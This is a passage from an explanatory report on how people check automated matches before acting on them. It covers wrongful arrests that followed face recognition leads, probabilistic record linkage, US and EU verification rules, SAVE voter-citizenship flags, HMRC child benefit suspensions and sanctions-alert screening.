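| 24 December | The jail releases her, 163 days after her arrest |

Some of the delay had causes other than the face match. FindLaw attributes the long wait in Tennessee to her fight against extradition, and Gulf News reports that part of the wait was due to unrelated probation violations. Another 36 days passed because nobody had told the Fargo police that their suspect was in the local jail.

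Lipps's bank records led to her release because they showed purchases in Tennessee at the times of the thefts. The case ended 11 days after her lawyer raised the alibi. A detective could probably have prevented the arrest by asking for those records in June or telephoning her. Her lawyers told KFGO (2026), a local radio station, that they had seen no sign that anyone had checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota. Nate Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, claims in A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) that the police also had the thief's fingerprints and DNA. If so, they could have tested the match without her help.

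Zibolski acknowledged that his officers had overlooked steps and said that a supervisor might have asked for more work before the case went to prosecutors, but he saw no sign of malice. He apologised to the public but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He also disputed reports that she had left the jail with no help, saying that a detective had offered her a hotel room and a way home and that she had declined. His interim successor told A&E that the department could still refile the charges, so Fargo has not cleared her.

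In September 2026, Lipps sued Fargo and Detective Lucas Heck for $10 million. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports her claim that a West Fargo investigator had considered the same lead and declined to seek a warrant. She also alleges that she looks nothing like the thief and that Heck presented the lead as a positive identification.

In their November answer, Fargo and Heck deny that Heck misrepresented the result or relied on it alone, and they claim immunity, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. But they admit that the department had no written policy on face recognition and didn't train its officers in it. Fargo wrote its current documentation rules only after the case became public. The two sides disagree mainly about what Heck told the prosecutor and the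 judge, and the warrant application should help settle that.

### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

On 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next day, an officer took two photographs of a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The account of what happened next comes largely from the ACLU's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which gives Dillon's side of the case.

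Scott O'Connell, the lead investigator, sent pictures of the man to neighbouring agencies. At the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, Sergeant James Walters ran them through a face recognition program. According to O'Connell's notes for 15 December, Walters reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, was a "93% match on facial features".

The 93% figure was a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the man. The ACLU believes that Walters sent the result without the other candidates, their scores or a warning that it was only a lead, and that no colleague reviewed it. O'Connell had a name and a high score, but no information about how many other people looked about as similar.

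O'Connell telephoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon remembers him saying that he was looking at the booking photograph and the video and was convinced. This seems to have been the only time a police officer compared the two faces before the lineup, and O'Connell already knew the score and the name when he did it. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, offered to cooperate and described a scar from his hairline to his nose. The ACLU alleges that O'Connell never looked for the scar in the footage.

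On 10 January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon's and wrote that she was completely sure. She had been busy on the night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer. Two days later, a search of number-plate cameras found no trace of Dillon's two vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. This didn't prove he was elsewhere, since he could have come in another car. But Dillon was from Fort Myers, and somebody should have asked how he could be a regular customer in Jacksonville Beach.

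The ACLU alleges that the investigation then stopped until O'Connell applied for a warrant on 31 July.

| What the application included | What O'Connell allegedly left out |
|---|---|
| A "93% match on facial features" | The poor pictures, and his department's rule that a result is only a lead |
| The manager had picked Dillon's photograph | She had called the man a regular, and Dillon lived 300 miles away |
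| The officer had shown the photographs one at a time | The officer had then shown all six together |
| Nothing about Dillon's own account | His denial, his scar and his offer to cooperate |
| Nothing about his vehicles | The negative number-plate search |

A judge signed the warrant the next day. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to pay for his release, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

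O'Connell could also have looked for the real offender. If the man was a regular, older footage might have shown his face more clearly. The ACLU believes he ordered online or through an app, in which case McDonald's might have had his payment details. The police allegedly requested neither the footage nor the payment details, and never showed the girl any photographs.

Jacksonville Beach's written policy required officers to make the agency's "own identity determination" and not to act solely on the software's results. But it did not explain what such a determination involved, so an officer who looked at two pictures and felt convinced could believe he had complied. A rule that a supervisor must first see one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the face would have made it harder for O'Connell to believe he had complied.

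### Jalil Richardson and two witnesses

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville paid $30,000 for a car in a supermarket car park and learned it was stolen when he tried to register it. Police had footage from the car park and a copy of the forged Georgia identity card the seller had shown. A patrol officer ran a face search that led to Richardson, who lived nearly 400 miles away in Charlotte.

Richardson's wife first made the 85% score public. In Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*, she quotes an officer as giving it as the reason for the charges. The State Attorney's Office later said in Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* that it considered an 85% match and two eyewitness identifications enough for probable cause.

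The buyer and his brother had both picked Richardson from photo lineups. The sheriff's office says each had spent about 30 minutes with the seller. According to its statement in Action News Jax's *JSO*, the buyer identified Richardson again at a court hearing, and two judges in turn found probable cause.

But Richardson's time sheets showed that he had been at work in Charlotte during the sale. Atlanta Black Star's *'I Lost Everything'* (2026) repeats a local television report that his lawyer showed the time sheets to the police, but that neither the police nor prosecutors were satisfied. Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and at least 50 more in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the case more than a year after the sale. By then he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

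A call to Richardson's employer before the arrest would probably have been enough to rule him out. Richardson says that nobody contacted him or checked whether he had been in Florida, and the sheriff's published statements don't mention such a check.

### What the sheriffs' offices replied

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denies that face recognition decided Richardson's case. It says the software was one tool that suggested a possible suspect, whom two witnesses then identified. It also calls the similarity score "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are". A reader could easily take that to mean the probability that the two pictures show the same man, which was the mistake in Dillon's case.

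Sheriff T.K. Waters had described a much stricter standard when a reporter asked him about Dillon in 2025. He said he would probably throw anyone out of his office who offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, and that there had "better be a lot more", according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. In Richardson's case, the additional evidence the sheriff's office cites is mostly the lineups.

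The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs FACES, a face database that police across Florida use, and Dillon originally sued its sheriff too. In Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, the office replies that results "are never 'matches'" and that police have to investigate independently. If they don't, it blames people, not the technology. That is a fair response to arrests based on a search result alone, but it doesn't help much with Dillon and Richardson, whose investigators could say that the lineup was their independent investigation.

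### Why a lineup repeats the match

A witness who picks the software's lookalike from a lineup is responding to the same resemblance the software found, as the bank clerk might have done with Peter Hale's photograph. The ACLU adds that the fillers, the other people in the lineup, make this more likely because police choose them to resemble the suspect, not the culprit. An innocent suspect is therefore likely to be the person in the lineup who looks most like the face the witness remembers.

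How much a choice proves depends on how much more often witnesses pick the right man than an innocent one:

odds after the lineup = odds before × (chance of a pick if he is the culprit ÷ chance of a pick if he is innocent)

Suppose a face search has a one in five chance of having found the culprit, and a witness would pick the culprit half the time. We can roughly estimate how often a witness would pick an innocent suspect from Argueta and colleagues' lineup experiment. If police found him through a fingerprint or a tip, we can use the 6% rate for an average filler. If software found him by his face, we can use the 20% rate for a close lookalike.

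| | Innocent suspect is no special lookalike | Innocent suspect is a lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a witness picks him | 6% | 20% |
| Chance that police have the culprit after one pick | 68% | 38% |
| Chance after two witnesses pick the same man | 95% | 61% |

The figures are only an illustration, but they show why the Jacksonville police should have given less weight to two confident witnesses. Even 61% is too high, because it assumes that the witnesses err independently when the suspect is a lookalike. Someone who resembles the seller unusually closely is likely to fool both brothers.

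The identification in court added even less, because the buyer had already picked Richardson's photograph and might have recognised him from the lineup rather than the car park. Richardson and his wife both say that the other men in the lineup looked nothing like him. If so, he would have stood out even more. The sheriff's statement also describes those men as "potential suspects". If that is literally true, police could have pursued almost anyone the buyer picked, whereas picking a filler whom police know to be innocent shows that a witness is guessing.

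A lineup can still help after a face search, because a witness who rejects the suspect gives police a good reason to doubt the match. Lipps's lawyer argues that Fargo police should have held one. It might have helped, particularly if the card carried a stranger's picture, since Lipps would then have had no special resemblance to the woman the bank staff had met. But if a witness picks the suspect, that can't serve as the independent evidence for an arrest, so the Detroit settlement doesn't accept it.

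Police could reduce the problem by choosing lineup fillers who fit the witness's description of the culprit. The software's candidate would probably still look the most like the culprit because, unlike the fillers, he was found by searching thousands or millions of faces. Police can avoid the problem by checking where he was on the day of the crime, since a time sheet doesn't depend on what he looks like.

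### The right face and the wrong man

A man used the dating app Skout to contact an undercover officer in Jacksonville who was posing as a 13-year-old girl, and sent her two photographs. Sheriff's deputies ran them through FACES, which matched them to a 38-year-old assistant manager at a supermarket. The photographs did show the manager, but a known sex offender had copied them from the manager's Facebook page and was using them as his own, according to Biometric Update's summary of an investigation by the Florida Trib, a news site.

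The deputies arrested the man in the photographs. After he paid bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his two children, one of them a baby. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, puts the financial cost at $45,000 and reports that a police report remained after a judge ordered the case expunged. The Florida Trib calls him Nick and withholds his full name so that he can find work. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops*, quotes his family calling the arrest "life-ruining" and finds that the deputy responsible was missing from a list of officers with credibility problems.

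The search in this case correctly identified the person in the photographs but did not show who had sent them. Better face comparison would have made the case worse, because additional blind reviewers would have confirmed the match and the deputies would have felt more certain. The same problem arose in the Miles case in New Jersey, where the probe image was an Instagram profile picture.

To establish who sent the messages, the police needed evidence about the account. Skout might have held a telephone number or login records that led to a different person or address. The police could also have searched the internet for the two photographs. Finding them on a Facebook page that others could see would have shown that someone other than the man in them could have sent them. Biometric Update reports that the deputies relied solely on the face match. This is a finding by journalists, not a court,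 but none of the published facts suggests another link between Nick and the messages.

The forged cards in the Lipps and Richardson cases carry the same risk. A criminal may supply a photograph of anyone, and a fraudster has good reason not to use his own. The search request form should require the detective to state whether the picture comes from a camera that filmed the crime or from the suspect. If the suspect supplied it, the detective has to show separately that it is a picture of the suspect.

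### Fifteen known cases

As of June 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on an incorrect face recognition result. In more than half, a witness had picked the wrongly matched person from a photo lineup. Wessler had put the total at 14 a month earlier. In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre, said there were at least 16, according to *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, a summary of a Fox News report by the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy.

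These counts include only cases that became public, which can take years. The ACLU gives the dates of arrest and publication for most of them. Randal Reid's arrest in November 2022 made the news two months later, but Kimberlee Williams's arrest in June 2021 wasn't reported until April 2026. So the total for recent years will probably rise even if police make no further mistakes.

Other cases may never become public. Wessler thinks the count is far too low because police often don't tell defence lawyers or judges that they used the software. A defendant who doesn't know about the search can't blame it for the arrest, and one who pleads guilty to get out of jail may never have a reason to ask whether police used it.

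The total also depends on which arrests are counted. Nick's arrest doesn't fit the ACLU's definition, because the software matched his face correctly. Alain Osorio's case in Kentucky seems to fit, but he is not among the 14 people the ACLU names in its lawsuit for Dillon. He may be the fifteenth case or may have been left out of the count.

These totals don't give an error rate without a denominator, such as the number of arrests after a face search, and no national figure for that appears alongside the count. The number of searches is not a suitable substitute, because most searches may lead to no arrest. For example, the ACLU says that FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, or about 670,000 in seven years. Dividing 15 by that total gives one wrongful arrest in 45,000 searches, which would make the technology look extremely safe, but the 15 cases come from the whole country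 and FACES is only one database.

The number of known wrongful arrests doesn't show that face matches are usually wrong, because nobody has counted the arrests in which the match was right. The known cases can show how the mistakes happened, but they may not be typical, because a person with time sheets or bank records can prove an alibi and attract a lawyer, while someone who was at home alone may have no way to show that the match was wrong.

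### How a lead turns into an identification

In Fargo, the claim against the woman became stronger as it passed from one official to the next. West Fargo's police chief spoke of a person with "similar features". Fargo's detective made her a suspect, a prosecutor asserted probable cause and a judge agreed. After the case became public, Fargo's mayor told KFGO that the warrant meant a court had found probable cause. The mayor was citing the warrant in support of the police work that had produced it, although neither the judge nor the prosecutor is known to have had any evidence beyond what the police supplied.

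The match to Dillon changed in a similar way as officers passed it on. The software produced a possible match, Walters turned it into a percentage, and O'Connell's warrant application described the man in the lineup as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters". A judge could reasonably have read this as two separate identifications. If each officer had to forward the original result verbatim, with the probe image and the other candidates, the next reader could at least see how weak the lead was at the start.

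Every officer and witness in these cases knew or could guess that somebody already suspected the person, so they all seem to have looked at the face with the kind of hint that swayed people in the laboratory. Most of the evidence that cleared these people was unrelated to their faces. In the cases of Lipps and Richardson, the defence lawyer produced that evidence after the client had spent weeks or months in jail.

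Gaps in the records make it harder to find out what went wrong. When the ACLU sued on Dillon's behalf in June 2026, it named FACES as the system that had found him. Five weeks later, it amended the complaint, removing that statement and dropping the Pinellas sheriff from the suit. It also added that Jacksonville Beach had no guidance on any system other than FACES, which suggests that the search may have been run on a different system. Two and a half years after the search, Dillon's lawyers apparently could not say with confidence which software had produced the 93%.

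Minnesota police held Kylese Perryman, then 19, for five days in 2021 over a carjacking and robberies, and it is unclear who identified him. Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023) describes several conflicting accounts. A prosecutor said that county analysts had identified him, a detective had compared the photographs himself, and the county later stated that its analysts had tried face recognition but found the images too unclear to use. If the last account is right, the software may have had no part in the mistake. A signed and dated entry for each comparison would have shown who made it.

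Wessler also claims, in the same summary of the Fox News report, that some police deliberately avoid recording their use of the technology. None of the four main cases proves that. In Fargo, one detail missing from the referral was enough to lead to a wrongful arrest. Zibolski learned only in March 2026, eight months after the arrest, that West Fargo had searched with the photograph on the card. If the referral had included one line identifying the probe photograph, the detective would have known before he asked for a warrant that no software had compared Lipps with the woman in the bank.

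## Checking matches between names and official records

A wrong match on name and date of birth can stop someone's income or cancel a voter's registration. In several recent failures, the people who should have caught such mistakes either skipped the check or could check the match only against the data that had produced it.

### How software scores a pair of records

Suppose a pension office compares its files with the national register of deaths. One file belongs to Peter Hale, and the register contains a Hale with the same date of birth but a different postcode. The office should stop his pension if both records describe the same man, but if they don't, stopping it would leave a living man without an income.

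The standard way to score such a pair is *probabilistic record linkage*, which Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two Canadian government statisticians, set out in 1969. It uses two numbers for each field:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. Typing errors, marriages and house moves keep it below 1.
- *u* is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people.

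A field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the score. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person. With illustrative values, Hale's pair scores as follows:

| Field | Result | *m* | *u* | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.57 |
| Date of birth | Agrees | 0.97 | 0.00004 | +14.57 |
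| Postcode | Disagrees | 0.8 | 0.001 | −2.32 |
| Total | | | | +18.82 |

A matching date of birth is the strongest evidence that two records belong to the same person, because strangers rarely share one. People move often enough that two records for the same person will have different postcodes one time in five, so a postcode mismatch counts only slightly against a match.

A score of 18.8 multiplies the odds of a match by about 461,000. If the odds that a given register entry is Hale's start at one in a million, they rise to 0.46 to 1, which is a probability of 0.46/1.46, or about 32%. Because the starting odds are so low, two records with the same surname and date of birth are still more likely to belong to two people than to one.

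Fellegi and Sunter's method has two thresholds. The software links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to *clerical review*, where a person decides. If the pension office wants to link pairs only when the probability of a match is at least 99%, and reject them only when it is at most 1%, the thresholds are 26.6 and 13.3 points. Hale's pair scores between them, so it goes to a reviewer. Fellegi and Sunter proved that this kind of rule sends the fewest pairs to review for any error rates an organisation is willing to accept.

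As with faces, the same evidence is less conclusive in a larger database. Texas has about 18 million registered voters. If the office searched a file of that size, the starting odds would be one in 18 million, and the same 18.8 points would give a match probability of only 2.5%.

Adding up the points also assumes that, when two records belong to different people, agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more likely. This assumption fails for twins. If the dead man were Hale's twin brother and lived with him, the postcode would agree too, and the score would rise to 30.8 points. The software would calculate a match probability above 99.9% and link the records without human review. An office that stops pensions should therefore have a person review any pair with different first names, however high its score.

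### What a clerical reviewer can add

A reviewer who sees only the surname, date of birth and postcode has no more information than the software, so she needs another source. Suppose she finds a place of birth in both records. This field agrees in 90% of true matches (*m* = 0.9) and 2% of non-matches (*u* = 0.02). If it agrees here, the probability that the records belong to the same man rises from 32% to 95%. If it disagrees, the probability falls to less than 5%. The licensing office's records might settle the matter. If they show that the licence holder renewed in person last month, he can't be the man whose death was recorded in January.

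The UK's Office for National Statistics publishes the Clerical Resolution Online Widget, software that its own reviewers can use. It shows records side by side and saves the reviewer's decision, with an optional comment, in the same file as the data. Comments can be optional in statistics, where one wrong link barely changes a total, but reviewers whose decisions can stop someone's pension should have to give their reasons and the evidence for them.

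Besides the usual details of who decided and when, the entry for Hale could contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Records compared | Pension file as of 1 March, death register as of 4 March |
| Agreement | Surname and date of birth agree, postcode differs, no first name on the register entry |
| Score | 18.8 points, hidden until the reviewer had decided |
| Other source | Licensing office: claimant renewed his licence in person on 20 February, five weeks after the date of death |
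| Decision | Different people |
| Still unknown | Whether the dead man was a relative |

The fourth line is the most important because it lets a colleague see whether the reviewer had grounds for rejecting the match. The last line is there so the office knows the same pair could come up again the next time it runs the comparison.

### What US law requires before an agency acts

American law has required a check of this kind since 1988, when Congress added rules on computer matching to the Privacy Act. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) explains that a federal agency may not disclose records through a matching programme without a written agreement. Section 552a(p) of the Act then limits what an agency can do with the results. Before it cuts a benefit or takes other adverse action because of a match,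 it must do the following:

1. independently verify the information
2. send the person a notice with its findings and explain how to contest them
3. wait until the time for a reply has passed, which is 30 days unless the programme has its own deadline

Verification means investigating and confirming the specific facts the agency wants to act on, which takes more than rechecking the two matched records. If a match suggests that a claimant has undeclared savings, the agency has to find out how much money there is, whether the claimant could actually use it, and when.

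An agency's data integrity board can waive verification for some information about benefits another agency has paid, if the board is highly confident that the information is accurate. An agency can also act sooner if waiting would threaten public health or safety.

The section places the duty on "the agency" and requires it to look for new evidence, but doesn't require the file to name the employee who verified the facts. It also doesn't require verification by a second person, which the AI Act does require for some biometric matches.

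The Act's main weakness is its scope. Its definition of a matching programme centres on federal benefits and payrolls, which do not include voter registration. The plaintiffs in the League of Women Voters case also sued to enforce the matching rules, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided the case on other grounds without ruling on that claim.

### Linked identities in the EU

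The EU's Regulation 2019/817 sets up a *multiple-identity detector*, which looks for the same person under different names across the EU's border and visa databases. When it finds a possible connection that it can't resolve, it creates a yellow link, and an official has to compare the identities and replace it with another colour:

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Yellow | Nobody has checked the identities yet |
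| Green | The records belong to different people |
| White | The records belong to the same person, who has a legitimate reason for any differences |
| Red | Someone is using several identities, or another person's identity, without justification |

A woman who changed her name when she married should get a white link, and a man travelling on a stranger's passport should get a red one. If the check follows a traveller's registration at the border, the official starts it in the traveller's presence and has to listen to any explanation. The regulation also says that a red link must not by itself have legal consequences for the person.

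Under Article 34, the stored *identity confirmation file* includes the link, references to the linked data, the date and "the authority responsible for the manual verification". The file doesn't name the official who verified the link, and it has no field for the official's reasons.

Investigators may still be able to find the official, because member states must log their authorised staff's queries. But Article 36 normally requires member states to erase those logs after a year, while the link can last as long as the linked records remain in the databases. A traveller who challenges a three-year-old red link could learn which authority created it, but perhaps not who compared the identities or why. Adding a staff number and a one-sentence explanation to the file would solve this without revealing the official's name to everyone who can see the link.

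### Voter rolls and the SAVE system

The US Department of Homeland Security built SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In May 2025, the department connected it to Social Security records and let states upload whole voter lists. According to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), states had run tens of millions of voter records through it by June 2026.

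SAVE follows fixed rules, and the court's account describes no machine learning. An election office uploads names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers. For each voter, the Social Security Administration reports whether the number, name and date of birth match (true or false) and returns a citizenship code. If the code suggests that the person is not a citizen and SAVE has their immigration number, it searches other federal databases, and a federal employee may review the responses. If SAVE has no immigration number for the person, the automated search ends and SAVE requests more information from the state.

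The people who most need a human check may not get one. Election offices rarely have voters' immigration numbers, and the standard agreement tells them to ask the voter for proof of citizenship instead.

The main problem is out-of-date information in records that match the right person. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia notes that they don't have to report their new citizenship until they need a new card or claim a benefit. The name, number and date of birth can therefore all match while the citizenship code is wrong. A higher matching threshold would not help, because the error is in the record itself.

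ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected results from counties in Texas and Missouri, and KJZZ's *Mayes* (2026), a report by an Arizona radio station, gives figures for Maricopa County:

| County | Voters flagged | What later checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 citizens, 14 who had stated on their forms that they weren't citizens, 58 unresolved |
| Travis, Texas | 97 | At least 11 citizens |
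| St. Louis, Missouri | 691 | 133 still flagged after corrections |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 33 still flagged after corrections |
| Maricopa, Arizona | 207 | Of the 60 who had voted, 52 eligible and 8 noncitizens |

Denton County's error rate is at least 14%, since 12 of the 84 flagged voters were citizens. The rate is 46% among the 26 whose status is clear, but the people who answered a letter may not be typical of those who didn't. Across the 97 Texas counties that supplied data, just over 5% of flagged voters had turned out to be citizens, which is also a minimum.

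SAVE flags only a small share of voters. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune counted about 4,200 flagged people among some 35 million registered voters in seven states, or roughly 0.01%. But a system can be right about nearly everyone and still be wrong about many of the people it flags, and only those people have to prove anything. The Washington Times (2026) reports that federal employees got the right answer in 98% of SAVE's manual checks in 2025, compared with 99% a year earlier. It is hard to draw conclusions from this rate because it covers only cases that reached an employee and doesn't give the share of flags that were wrong.

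SAVE also found people who should not have been on the rolls. The Texas Tribune reports that officials in at least seven counties had registered 94 people who had correctly stated that they weren't citizens. None of them had voted. A reviewer could find these mistakes by reading the original registration form. A clerk in Boone County confirmed that a man was a citizen the same way, because his form carried the initials of one of her staff, who had registered him at his naturalisation ceremony.

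### Nobody's job to check

Missouri told its counties to bar flagged voters from voting while the state verified the results. Texas sent its counties a list of 2,724 people to investigate in October 2025, but many clerks didn't know how, and some simply mailed letters demanding proof of citizenship.

The Texas Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, keeps copies of the documents that applicants use to prove citizenship or lawful presence. The secretary of state's office didn't check this obvious source before it sent out the lists, and its spokesperson told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that it was not an investigative agency. Federal officials said that states had to decide how to use the results. In its *DHS v. League of Women Voters Stay Application* (2026), the U.S. Department of Homeland Security told the Supreme Court that SAVE "does not disqualify any voter"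 and only notifies the states. Under these positions, each office could leave verification to another office.

The Texas office finally asked for the licence records on 4 May 2026 and had the results by 16 June. In August, it told counties to reinstate voters whose citizenship the records confirmed, according to The Texas Tribune. The state's elections director said most of SAVE's data agreed with the licence records, but nobody could say how many citizens had wrongly lost their registration in the meantime.

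Sending a letter to a voter doesn't count as verification, because the voter has to do the checking. Officials may also treat a missing reply as evidence. Texas counties cancelled registrations when people didn't reply within 30 days, although people miss deadlines for many reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Texan, a citizen since he was 16, whose letter looked like junk mail and who missed the deadline because his new passport took too long to arrive. In Utah, fewer than 2,000 of more than 5,000 voters had replied to similar letters, Human Rights Watch reports in *US* (2026). The others could vote only in federal races unless they brought proof of citizenship to the polls.

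Arizona's election manual sets a better standard by requiring a recorder to cancel a registration when the office "confirms" that the voter isn't a citizen. The state attorney general's office argued that suspicion doesn't meet that standard. Maricopa County's recorder had nevertheless marked flagged voters as not eligible. Two weeks before the November 2026 election, he had still not restored 24 people whom the county attorney had cleared.

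The counties' poor records also make the system hard to evaluate. When PolitiFact asked Polk County, Florida, how many voters SAVE had flagged and how many of them were citizens, the elections supervisor said her office couldn't produce the numbers. It could only say that it had removed 69 noncitizens, which isn't enough to calculate an error rate.

In June 2026, the district court ruled that the expanded system broke privacy and Social Security law. In September, the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the government use it again while the case continues, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. In October, the same district judge struck down a related Justice Department programme that collected state voter rolls, according to a Reuters report relayed by Latina Lista's *Since When Is Registering to Vote a Red Flag?* (2026).

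### Names that matched nobody

Before the 2026 election, the Justice Department gave California a list of 20,930 suspected noncitizens and asked the state to set their ballots aside. Federal officials had built such lists by comparing immigration data with commercially available voter rolls, according to The Pulse of NH's *States push back on Trump's noncitizen voting claims*. No published account explains the matching method, so it is unclear whether officials used fixed rules or machine learning.

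Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, could not match 8,880 of the names on the Justice Department's list, or 42%, to the state's current voter file, according to Salon's *Trump DOJ's California noncitizen voter list riddled with errors* (2026). They also found at least 22 people on the list who appeared to be citizens. The analysis was evidence for a group suing the government. An unmatched name doesn't prove that someone is a citizen, and some people may have moved or left the rolls since the commercial file appeared, but a county can't set aside the ballot of someone it can't find.

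The top election official in Butte County checked his 47 names himself. He found that 32 were not on the active rolls and another seven came with too little information to match "with confidence". Clerical review is meant for cases like these seven. An official who felt obliged to answer yes or no could have cast suspicion on any local voter with a similar name. A federal appeals court refused to order California to separate the ballots.

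### Child benefit and the flight home

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), made a similar mistake with travel records. In 2025, it looked for parents who had moved abroad but still received child benefit. The Home Office matched claimants' names, National Insurance numbers, dates of birth and addresses with airline data and reported those who seemed to have left and stayed away. The check used a fixed rule about the length of an absence, with no sign of machine learning.

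By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It later confirmed that 59% were eligible and 38% were not, while the remaining cases were still open, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

In many of the published examples, the Home Office had found the right person but HMRC had drawn the wrong conclusion. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a mother in Belfast who flew to Italy and came home through Dublin. Nobody checks passports at the Irish land border, so the data showed her leaving the UK but not returning. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that another family never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, but the airline data recorded their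 intention to travel.

HMRC knew about these gaps. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost money. HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned to use for the full programme, so it brought in temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension.

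HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, not an automated system, decided to suspend each payment. But the staff's check was close to worthless because they had lost the one source that could have contradicted the travel data.

HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check in late October and had restored 5,327 suspended payments by mid-November. It could have avoided most of those suspensions by running the same check in August. An internal audit found that working-level staff had made the change and that no senior official was responsible for the whole programme. The National Audit Office also found that the search had unintentionally covered five years of travel instead of the pilot's 12 months, and that nobody noticed at first.

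The final percentages are uncertain. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some of the 59% may not have qualified. It also ended payments to people who never replied, so some of the 38% may have been eligible. PublicTechnology (2026) reports that HMRC had resumed 17,048 payments by the end of December, about 3,000 more than the 59% implies. HMRC may have resumed some payments before it finished its enquiries.

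In March 2026, HMRC started again with 50 cases a week. It now checks payroll records first and gives claimants a month to reply before it suspends anything. American law has required a similar sequence since 1988.

### Michigan and Australia

Both mistakes have older precedents. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find fraud by comparing claimants' records with employers'. It followed fixed rules and treated many discrepancies and unanswered questionnaires as deliberate fraud. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2018 that a state review had found 85% of about 40,000 fully automated fraud findings to be wrong, along with 44% of about 22,600 findings in which a person had some part. Human involvement seems to have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44% error rate is still too high.

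Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. A student who earned 13,000 dollars in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned 500 dollars every fortnight, including when she had no work. The government then asked her to repay benefits she had been entitled to. In 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.73 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. The tax record usually belonged to the right person, so checking payslips would have prevented the error, but matching names more carefully would not.

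### Clearing a sanctions alert

Banks have to check their customers and payments against government sanctions lists of people and companies. Screening software raises an alert when a name is similar enough to one on a list, and an analyst decides whether both names refer to the same person or company. Simple name comparison and basic fuzzy matching follow fixed rules, but some newer products use machine learning to rank or close alerts.

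A strict name-matching setting misses names that are written slightly differently in two records. In 2019, Apple agreed to pay $466,912 to settle a case with the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US sanctions authority. Apple's software had failed to match "SIS DOO" in its own records with "SIS d.o.o." on OFAC's sanctions list.

A loose setting can flag people who only share a name with someone on a list. In 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because a TransUnion credit report matched his name to the sanctions list. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. With the values in Hale's example, a different date of birth would have divided the odds of a match by about 33. When Ramirez's lawsuit reached the US Supreme Court in 2021, it covered 8,185 people with similar alerts. The court let 1,853 of them, whose reports had gone to businesses,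 claim damages over the alerts.

OFAC advises banks to check first for simple differences, such as a customer who is a person when the listed name belongs to a ship. The analyst then compares the complete list entry, including aliases, nationality and date of birth, with what the bank knows about the customer. If the bank lacks much of this information, it should get more. If several details match, it should contact OFAC.

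The analyst's note should therefore identify a difference that rules the customer out, such as "Listed person born in Minsk in 1951. Customer born in Leeds in 1984, passport seen. Different people." A note that reads "False positive, name only" doesn't show what she checked. If the list gives no date of birth, she can't count that as a difference and needs to find another one. She should also record the version of the list, because governments add aliases and birth dates later, and an alert she cleared correctly in March might need a different answer in June.

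Since March 2025, US rules have required companies to keep records of transactions covered by sanctions for ten years, up from five. Keeping the notes on cleared alerts for as long would be sensible, because if a bank wrongly clears a listed person, the note may be its only evidence that it took reasonable care.

### When AI clears the alert

Most alerts concern innocent namesakes, so banks have a strong reason to let AI close them. This also makes it easy to overstate the AI's accuracy. If one alert in 1,000 is real, a program that closes every alert is right 99.9% of the time but misses every real match.

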